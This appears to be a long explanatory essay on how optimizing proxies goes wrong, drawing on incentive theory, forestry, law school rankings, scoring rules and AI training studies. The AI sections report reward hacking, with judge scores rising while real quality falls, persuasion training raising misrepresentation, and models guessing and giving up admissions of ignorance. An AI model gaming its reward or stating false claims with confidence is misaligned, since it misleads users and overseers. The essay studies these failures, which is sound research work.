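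The conclusion follows almost immediately from Actual Balance, so a critic could say that the condition assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Its merit is that people can judge case by case whether it holds. In Neth's example, a university department maximizes its number of publications and ignores their significance. Actual Balance holds if no quantity of entirely insignificant papers would be better than what the department produces today, which seems right for most departments. The condition also requires only that people can rank outcomes against the present, and the ranking may have gaps, so it can hold even if wellbeing doesn't come in amounts or some goods can't be compared.

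If utility does come in amounts, people can also calculate how much of it they lose by maximizing a proxy. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy, which is about 2.4 in the example. Discovering and pursuing what people really value is worthwhile if doing so would use up less utility than that. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting point minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. It is 1.75 for people who start at (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, for those who start at (2, 2).

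*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses the status quo as a benchmark, because an AI agent that falls short of the best possible result may still do good. Under its definition, an agent's performance is detrimental only if people would have been better off without the agent. But even a robot that knocks over a vase meets that test, so the paper adds a second benchmark, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The closer the outcome's value is to this second benchmark, the more the agent has undone of what people have built up, and the more catastrophic its performance. An earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), establishes conditions under which a very capable AI pursuing a fixed objective causes a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would have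 been safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

The theorem and Neth's conditions describe only where the process ends. True utility could start to fall after a week or after a century, depending on the route, which the model doesn't specify. The basic model also has no uncertainty, and only the robot changes the world. In practice, a department's reputation may decline because a rival has hired its best people, and the harm done by a proxy may appear years late. Both make it harder for people to notice that something is going wrong, and the usual remedies of stopping early, changing the proxy or using several depend on their noticing. Finally, nobody in the model behaves strategically. The robot just maximizes its proxy, while teachers and builders have their own interests and respond to the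 terms of the job.

### Why weak incentives can be best

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered. In the model, a bonus makes people work harder and also directs their attention to the measured tasks.

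Suppose a test measures the teaching of basic skills with some random error, and nothing measures the teaching of thinking skills. Teachers enjoy their work enough to teach some thinking skills without being paid extra for it. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is then

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for thinking skills. The Cs describe how the burden on the teacher grows with each kind of effort, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. The denominator grows with the error in the test (σ²) and the teacher's dislike of risk (r), so the bonus should be smaller when the test is less accurate.

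The new idea is in the numerator. To isolate it, suppose the test has no error, so that the denominator is 1, and let B₁ be 3 and B₂ be 4. If the two kinds of teaching don't compete, the best bonus is 3. If each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the best bonus falls to 1. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −1, and any positive bonus does more harm than good. A more accurate test can't fix this, because the harm comes from what the test leaves out. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger than 3.

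Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder can move effort freely between speed and care, and is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. With only that fee, the builder doesn't mind how the effort is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes, but any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder put all effort into speed. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Real builders are probably less extreme, since few would abandon all care for a tiny bonus, but the result helps to explain why home-building contracts seldom reward punctuality although delays are common.

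Other business practices fit the theory, though they don't rule out other explanations. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no bonus based on sales or profit, while franchisees, who owned theirs, paid at most a tenth of sales in royalties and kept the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, while a franchisee already has a reason to look after it. They also cite research on electronics firms, which were more likely to employ their own sales staff where they found individual sales hard to measure.

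As a further remedy, the theory suggests that an employer can put tasks that are easy to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure into another, with a fixed wage. A school could have one teacher drill arithmetic and another lead discussions. This works only when the tasks can be separated, and a fixed wage protects unmeasured work only if people are willing to do some of it without incentives.

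### Evidence from trained AI models

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI models, which developers likewise reward on only part of what they want. Machine learning also lets researchers watch a proxy and a better measure diverge as training proceeds. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking the results against real human judgments at every stage would be expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy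 and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas for the gold score in terms of d, a distance that grows as the optimized model's answers become less like the original model's. When they generated many answers and picked the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to earn more reward, the formula was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more data gave a higher peak. The researchers devised the first formula from selections among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

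Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting high proxy scores would partly select lucky errors, so the gold score would rise less than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or something else caused the fall. The experiment doesn't directly test the theorem, because the proxies were imperfect copies of the gold model and no particular features had been deliberately left out.

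In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimization may move the model from its starting point. When log M is smaller, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. The experiments closely fitted the predicted dependence on M, though in some of them log M without the square root fitted about as well. Either way, extra data brings steeply diminishing returns, and a developer with few comparisons should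 stop optimizing sooner.

The same curve appears when an AI judge replaces the reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to score each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger, more expensive judge scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which looked well organized but contained little. The stronger judge is also an AI model that could be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge would not make one score fall as the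 other rises.

True quality does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is maximized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm in this case, because the ranking is still correct. Quality can also fall from early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal reasoning was 50, 44 and 33 per cent at three early checkpoints, while its proxy reward rose. By the end of training, on a larger test, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, although the writing looked more lawyerly than ever. In other cases, quality falls while the proxy stays flat. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's reward held at 0.50 as its rate of exactly correct answers dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

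Such training can erode truthfulness. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, all simulated by AI models. Harmful behaviour such as misrepresentation and disinformation increased in 9 out of 10 cases. With one training method, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The other model was an exception, with its share falling from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. When real people compared sales texts from before and after training, they chose the trained version 520 times out of 925. These results illustrate Christiano's contrast between persuading people and informing them, but most of the increases in harmful behaviour were modest in absolute terms, and truthfulness stayed far from its lower bound.

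Rewarding only correct answers can nearly eliminate a model's admissions of ignorance. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems with a reward for each correct answer. Every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so a guess sometimes earned a reward and "I don't know" never did. After training, three of the models admitted ignorance on 2 per cent or less of a set of unanswerable problems. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded admissions of ignorance on those, the rates for these three models rose to between 73 and 90 per cent, though accuracy fell slightly on most tests of ordinary problems. The fourth and smallest model hardly improved. This remedy was available because the researchers could produce problems that mostly had no answer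 and check automatically for the words "I don't know", whereas nobody has a comparable check for the wellbeing of an online community.

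## Legibility and the loss of local knowledge

An official who taxes farms or plans schools for a whole country can't visit every village and must rely on maps, lists and totals. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott studied how officials simplify societies to make such summaries possible. He used the term legibility for the degree to which a distant authority can read and manage a place or an activity. Fixed surnames, standard weights and property maps all increase it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with a proxy and work out how maximizing it affects everything else. Scott's cases begin earlier, when officials choose what to record, and officials often go on to reorganize society to fit their records.

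### Counting and replanting the German forest

Scott opens with the German states of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, whose rulers wanted a steady income from timber. Their foresters estimated how much saleable wood a forest held and how much they could cut each year without running out. In one survey, assistants walked side by side through a sample plot and tagged each tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes. They then counted the nails left in their boxes to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. The assistants did not tag the undergrowth, the dead wood or the plants that villagers gathered for fodder and medicine.

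Foresters then made the forest itself simpler. They planted large, single-age stands of Norway spruce or Scots pine and cleared the underbrush so that lumberjacks could move about. DeLong (1999) recounts in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review of Scott's book, that the owners' profits grew for about a century. But the clearing left fewer kinds of insects, mammals and birds, and the soil regained fewer nutrients because there were few animals and no rotting wood. Storms brought down whole stands at once, and pests that attack a single species multiplied. In Scott's account, the forest ended up ecologically poor and produced timber inefficiently.

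Forest records support part of this account. In 1923 the forest scientist Wiedemann compared successive generations of spruce near Tharandt, in Saxony. Stands established between 1825 and 1845 grew in height more slowly than those established between 1700 and 1730, a difference of two levels in the tables foresters used to grade sites. Wiedemann blamed both forest management and the climate, so his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planting a single species.

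Growth later sped up. Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues (2018), in *Maintenance of long-term experiments for unique insights into forest growth dynamics*, analysed 577 long-term plots across Europe. They found that Scots pine stands now reach the total production of an old stand 50 years sooner than stands established a century earlier. They list several likely causes, including warmer weather, longer growing seasons, nitrogen from the air and the end of litter raking, in which people removed fallen leaves and needles, and the nutrients in them, from the forest. So simplified forests did not decline steadily, and the local custom of litter raking may have caused some of the earlier damage.

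A forester who cares only about wood also has a better case for pure spruce than Scott's story suggests. Pretzsch (2005), in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests*, imagines a site where pure spruce produces 800 tonnes of dry biomass per hectare and pure beech 480. If the two species don't affect each other, a half-and-half mixture produces 640. In the long-term experiments that Pretzsch and colleagues review, mixtures of spruce and beech produced on average 21 per cent more than this kind of calculation predicts. A gain of that size would bring the mixture to about 774 tonnes, still less than pure spruce. The main advantage of a mixture, which doesn't show up in yields from good decades, is that the beech can grow into the gaps if drought or insects kill the spruce.

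Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have destroyed much of Germany's spruce. Riedel (2024), in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory*, reports that the volume of standing spruce fell by 18.2 per cent between 2017 and 2022, while beech and oak had more standing timber in 2022 than in 2012. These figures don't separate pure stands from mixed ones, so they can't show how much of the loss mixing species would have prevented.

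Professional foresters had debated the danger long before. Hartig, one of the founders of forestry science, advised in 1804 that foresters should convert all mixed stands of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure ones as soon as they could. Von Cotta, writing in 1828, called the push for pure stands an old and harmful prejudice, and argued that storms and insects do less damage in mixed ones. Both men practised scientific forestry. Counting only timber, and then replanting whole forests before anyone had observed the result over a tree's lifetime, seems to have done more harm than counting trees.

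### Metis and dispersed knowledge

Scott generally attributes such failures to planners ignoring metis, a Greek word he uses for the practical knowledge people gain by doing something in a particular place. One of his examples is Native Americans' advice to New England settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a date in an almanac, this rule shifts planting earlier or later with the spring. But someone has to be there to watch the oaks, and much metis is harder to put into words than this rule.

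The economist Friedrich Hayek had already made a similar argument against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that practically everyone knows something useful that others don't about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half-empty. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* quotes his conclusion that planning from statistics cannot take direct account of these circumstances, so the planner must leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". But that person knows too little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek's solution was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economize without needing to know why.

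Much of the knowledge Hayek describes is facts that someone could write down given time, whereas metis is mostly skill. Scott also has less faith in markets, and a price omits as much context as any official statistic. DeLong, a social democrat who thinks Hayek won the argument about central planning, complains that Scott repeats Hayek's argument while largely overlooking its source. The argument gives a strong reason not to decide everything at the centre, but it doesn't show that governments should collect fewer statistics, since people on the spot can use them too.

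### Why institutions prefer numbers

Numbers that leave out so much remain popular partly because strangers can use them. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter describes information as communication between people who don't know one another and so have no personal basis for understanding. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen retells one of Porter's examples in *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. People once measured land in hides, a hide being the amount an average family needed to live on. Assessing a hide meant judging the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and how a drought would affect them all. Measuring acres requires no such judgment, and a minister who has never seen a farm can understand its acreage, but two farms of the same acreage may feed very different numbers of people.

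Numbers also protect the officials who use them. In Porter's account, officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust their judgment, because quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". When members of the US Congress worried about favouritism at the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds artists, they imposed an accountability system based on ticket sales. Experts in jazz or film could have judged which projects were original, but the public could not have checked whether the experts were helping their friends.

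Nguyen argues that some loss is inherent in the method. He gives every student essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. The comments can draw on hours of class discussion, and can pay more attention to style if the student hopes to become a journalist. An outsider would miss much of their meaning, and no administrator can average them. The letter grade is easy to understand and average because it leaves all of this out. For data to mean the same thing to people in different places, whoever collects them has to remove what only insiders can understand, and correcting a biased sample doesn't restore it.

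Sorting things into categories removes still more detail. The International Classification of Diseases, which governments use for statistics on causes of death, has separate codes for falls from beds, chairs, wheelchairs and commodes, but a single code for falls from trees, haystacks and embankments. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who study classification systems, take this as a sign of greater interest in urban accidents than in rural ones. A committee could add a code for haystacks, though it would have to persuade hundreds of offices to change their forms, but no new code would capture the conversations behind a teacher's comments. Nguyen's claim that the loss is unavoidable is therefore most convincing for knowledge that depends on a shared history. It is weaker for gaps in a list of categories, or for data that specialists collect for one another, since their common training lets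 them keep more detail.

Nguyen also distinguishes accuracy from mechanical objectivity, which means that anyone who follows the procedure gets about the same result. In the terms used earlier, mechanical objectivity resembles reliability, while accuracy is closer to validity. A legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent is mechanically objective, because any police officer with a breathalyser gets roughly the same reading. It is less accurate as a measure of impairment, since some drivers are impaired below the limit and others are not impaired slightly above it. Many drivers would still prefer a breathalyser test to an officer's judgement, which is a good reason to accept the error.

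### Value capture and the law school rankings

A simplified measure can change what people want as well as what officials know. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, defines value capture by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardized or numerical.
3. That version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

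Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not reached the daily step counts on their Fitbits. Wearing a step counter is not value capture if the wearer asks herself every few months whether she feels healthier, and gives it up if she doesn't. Capture can be hard to notice. An academic may sincerely say that she values understanding, yet judge every article she writes by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the number has replaced her way of applying the value, though she still describes the value as she did before.

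His main example comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. They interviewed law school staff and examined online discussions among prospective students. According to their account, no one ranked law schools until the magazine *US News & World Report* did. Before that, applicants read about each school's mission, visited, and asked people who knew it. Some schools concentrated on research or corporate law, and others on serving poor local communities.

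The magazine's formula gives the most weight to the grades and admission-test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that pursued a mission outside the formula dropped in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools have since abandoned their original missions and reorganized admissions and teaching around the rankings. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students the formula did not count at the time.

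Nguyen does not count all of this as value capture. A dean who chases a higher rank to protect donations may care about the same things as before, and her behaviour fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives. Most applicants, by contrast, seemed to care about rank itself and treated the top-ranked school as the best. Online discussions are weak evidence of this, because employers care about rankings too, so an applicant who only wanted a good job might write much the same things.

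The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report but came to care deeply about their rank. No concrete reward depended on it, though prestige may have mattered to them.

Value capture is often voluntary. People buy step counters because a clear score motivates them to walk, and Nguyen accepts that the benefits may sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. He objects that people who adopt a ready-made value stop adjusting it to their own circumstances.

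### What legibility is good for

Local knowledge can also help the powerful cheat. Scott describes lords who lent grain to peasants in small baskets and demanded repayment in larger ones. Once the law fixes the size of a basket, a peasant can prove the fraud to a judge who has never visited the village. Nguyen likewise calls data-based transparency a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and warns that relying on trusted local experts can allow corruption.

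Some threats are visible only in combined records. A doctor who sees one unusual case of pneumonia can't tell that an epidemic has begun. Scott credits the US Centers for Disease Control with discovering AIDS and Legionnaires' disease by collecting reports from a network of hospitals.

A large experiment in India tested whether people receive better services when the state can identify them more reliably. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied smartcards that used fingerprints to identify people collecting pensions or wages from a public employment scheme. The government of Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. In the subdistricts that got the cards first, wages arrived faster and more predictably, less money went missing before it reached recipients,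 and people did not lose access to the scheme. This is strong evidence about payments, which are easy to define and count, but weaker evidence about services such as teaching, where officials also have to know what a good service is.

A murderous government can use the same kind of record. In 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistical office mapped where the city's Jews lived, with one dot for every ten people, and such records helped the occupiers deport them. Some critics take examples like this to suggest that Scott chose the wrong main target. He traces the worst disasters to four things: legibility, a "high modernist" faith that experts can redesign society, an authoritarian state, and a population too weak to resist. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares this to blaming a wildfire on dry weather, brush, wind and a committed arsonist, and argues that the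 book should have been primarily a critique of authoritarianism.

Tanzania is a good test of that objection. Between 1973 and 1976, Julius Nyerere's government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages, where it hoped to provide schools, hospitals and clean water. Many ended up on poor soil or too far from their fields to guard their crops, and crowding helped cholera spread. If the farmers had been free to refuse, those with bad sites could have gone home, so coercion explains much of the harm. But a well-meaning official who coerced nobody would still have needed the farmers' help to choose the sites. The government made so many mistakes because it didn't know local conditions, and its authoritarian power made them much harder to correct.

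In *The Aestheticising Vice*, another review of the book, Paul Seabright (1999) objects that Scott ignores the successes of textbook knowledge. In the early 1970s a couple with no winemaking experience bought a vineyard in the Languedoc and followed the advice of two leading professors. A French guide compared their first vintage to Château Lafite. Seabright thinks people resist such stories, but forget their resistance when a child falls ill or they board an aeroplane. DeLong asks why Scott didn't write about English farming, where systematic experiments taught people which crop rotations would sustain high yields. Neither these examples nor Scott's cases, which he chose because they failed, show how often planners succeed. The Languedoc professors succeeded by applying general science to local facts, including the climate of that particular vineyard. Scott's best examples of failure lacked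 this combination.

### AI and the cost of keeping context

The database where Nguyen enters his grades has a small box for notes, but the notes have little influence on senior administrators because nobody can average them. AI language models remove part of this obstacle. They can transcribe interviews, read thousands of comments and answer questions about the whole collection, as well as score each item. A dean who once had only a drop-out rate could ask why students leave and read what they wrote. To the extent that institutions discarded context because reading it took too much work, they can now keep more of it.

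A model can use only what someone has recorded. If a teacher writes "much better than last time", the comment depends on an earlier essay and a conversation that may not be in the file. A busy dean will also want a summary, and a summary of ten thousand comments leaves out most of what is particular to each. The dean can at least return to the original comments with a different question, which wouldn't be possible if only letter grades had been recorded.

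The same technology can extend simplification to parts of life that used to escape it. Tanzanian farmers softened the government's plan through smuggling, unofficial trade and foot-dragging, which officials struggled to track. A government that can search every message and transcript could track much more. People who expect software to read their notes may also start writing for the software, much as the police officers Campbell described recorded crimes to suit a target.

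Someone still has to decide what the software should look for. The AI ethicists Sina Fazelpour and David Danks discuss algorithms that predict "student success", which administrators typically defined as graduating or not dropping out. That definition left out students' mental health and social lives. Nguyen once met researchers who had trained an AI system to make "good art" using the number of hours people spent watching Netflix. When he objected, they offered to use any large dataset with a better definition of good art. Today they could have a language model read what viewers wrote about each film, but they would still have to choose which viewers' idea of good art to use.

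## Truth and understanding

Software that predicts rain is easier to judge than software that makes art, because everyone can later agree on whether it rained. An arithmetic exam is also easy to judge because the examiner has an answer key. Where such a check exists, people can score how confident someone was as well as whether they were right. But a badly chosen rule for scoring confidence gives people a reason to misreport it.

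### Rules that reward honest confidence

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950. It counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between the outcome and the stated probability, so lower scores are better.

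Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. If she says so, she scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain of rain, her expected score is worse, at 0.30. In general, someone who believes q and states p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Nothing she says can change the first term, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes. The squaring is essential because, if the rule used the plain difference, she would expect a better score by claiming certainty (0.30) than by stating her belief (0.42).

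A proper scoring rule can only score forecasts on questions that eventually get an answer. A government that judged its advisers by Brier scores alone would give them a reason to prefer questions that resolve soon, such as next quarter's inflation, over whether a school reform will produce better citizens. The score also doesn't measure how the forecaster reached the prediction, so someone who predicts rain from an aching knee could score very well.

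### Why language models guess

Many tests of AI models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, often with great confidence. The researchers asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

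Suppose a model is 30 per cent sure of an answer, and a correct answer scores 1 point while "I don't know" scores zero. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing scores 0.3 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L).

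| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 30 per cent confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 per cent |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75 per cent |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90 per cent |

The errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for doing so. Developers use such tests to compare models, and they also train models on answers that a computer can check. More capable models will still face some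 questions that nobody can answer, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose telling the model how each question will be scored. They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025. They also tested a precaution: having the model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. When they didn't tell the models the scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would have rejected it. When they did, the precaution improved the score at every penalty they tried, but without the precaution all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points. A model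 that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, and the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminated admissions of ignorance, supports the same conclusion. It is less certain that test scores are the main reason hallucinations persist, since customers may also prefer a confident answer. Someone also has to set the penalty for wrong answers, because an answer key doesn't show how much each mistake matters. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

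### Persuading and informing

Many important questions have no answer key. A biography may contain fifty claims of unequal importance, and a political argument can mislead by what it omits even when every sentence in it is true. Persuasion is easier to measure, as Christiano points out, which raises the empirical question of what happens to accuracy when someone makes an AI model more persuasive.

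*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and varied the models' training and instructions. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An AI model with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

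Conversations with one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points on average. In the first experiment, more than a third of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive.

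Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. The fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive. In open models that anyone can download, choosing replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

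False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and after controlling for this, the number of false claims added nothing to the prediction. Models apparently make up more evidence when they have to produce more of it. But training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points, without a clear effect on persuasion. The experiments partly support Christiano's worry, because optimizing for persuasion often made the information less accurate. They measured opinions and the accuracy of claims, but not whether people ended up better informed, which would also depend on what the model left out.

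Persuasion would be a better proxy for informing people if true claims were more convincing than false ones, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), models allowed to lie could substantially strengthen or weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them. However, later corrections undid the damage, and large changes of belief were more common among people whose model had argued against the conspiracy.

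*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) helps to explain the mixture. When people were unsure at the start, AI models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. When people were confident in the truth, arguments for false claims were less persuasive. This advantage for the truth appeared in conversations but not when the model gave only a hint, and it was larger when the persuader was human. Humans arguing for the truth were about equally persuasive whether they had first answered the question correctly or not, which suggests that discussion can bring out the truth even when the person arguing for it doesn't believe it. But people probably consult AI mostly on questions they are unsure about, where the truth had no advantage.

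### Understanding and knowing facts

Someone can also be well informed without understanding. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a young child whose father tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child knows why the house burned down, but if he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, he doesn't understand why it did. Jonathan Kvanvig argues in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that someone can learn facts one at a time, but understanding requires grasping how they explain and support one another.

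Other philosophers think understanding is a kind of knowledge. Stephen Grimm takes it to be knowledge of causes, or more broadly of how one thing depends on another, so on his view the child has too little of it. Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities, including explaining something in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but different case. Both views suggest testing understanding in much the same way, by changing the case. An examiner could ask the child whether the house would have burned if a fuse had cut the current, because a memorized answer about faulty wiring would be little help with that question.

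*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of whether students understand motion, with questions that require almost no calculation. One question is about a collision between a heavy truck and a small car. The two exert equal forces on each other, but many students who could apply Newton's laws in calculations said that the truck exerts more. The wrong options were based on misconceptions that students held, so they appealed to anyone who had learned the formulas without changing their everyday picture of motion. When Eric Mazur gave the test at Harvard, a student asked him whether she should answer the way he had taught them or the way she naturally thought about these things.

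Mazur's ordinary exams had not revealed this problem, because students could pass them by recognizing a type of problem and applying the matching formula. In *Interactive-Engagement versus Traditional Methods* (1998), Richard Hake compared test scores from before and after 62 physics courses, which had 6,542 students in total. Traditional classes gained on average 23 per cent of the marks they had missed on the first test. Classes where students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback gained 48 per cent. Teachers chose to send Hake their results, so his courses may not be typical, but the gap is large.

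These inventories show that a simple test can measure a good deal of understanding if its designers know what mistakes people tend to make. They are also open to the problem Campbell described, because a teacher whose job depends on the scores can drill students on the truck question until they answer it correctly, even though they still picture the truck pushing harder.

### Tests of understanding in language models

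A test built around human mistakes may not work on a machine that makes different ones. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that a few well-chosen "keystone" questions can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, and the questions rule those out. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no human would, the same correct answers are much weaker evidence that it understands. The paper calls this false appearance of understanding "Potemkin understanding," after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great.

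Researchers tested language models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but often failed to recognize examples, produce them or edit them to fit. One model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. A person who made that mistake would usually have explained the scheme wrongly too.

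The failure rates are out of date, since these models were available in early 2025 and models have since proved major theorems, but the argument about validity is less dated. A high score on a human exam is evidence of understanding only to the extent that the model's possible errors resemble a human's. Testers can therefore ask for many different uses of each concept, as Hills's account would suggest. This takes more work than asking for a definition, but a computer can still mark much of the test.

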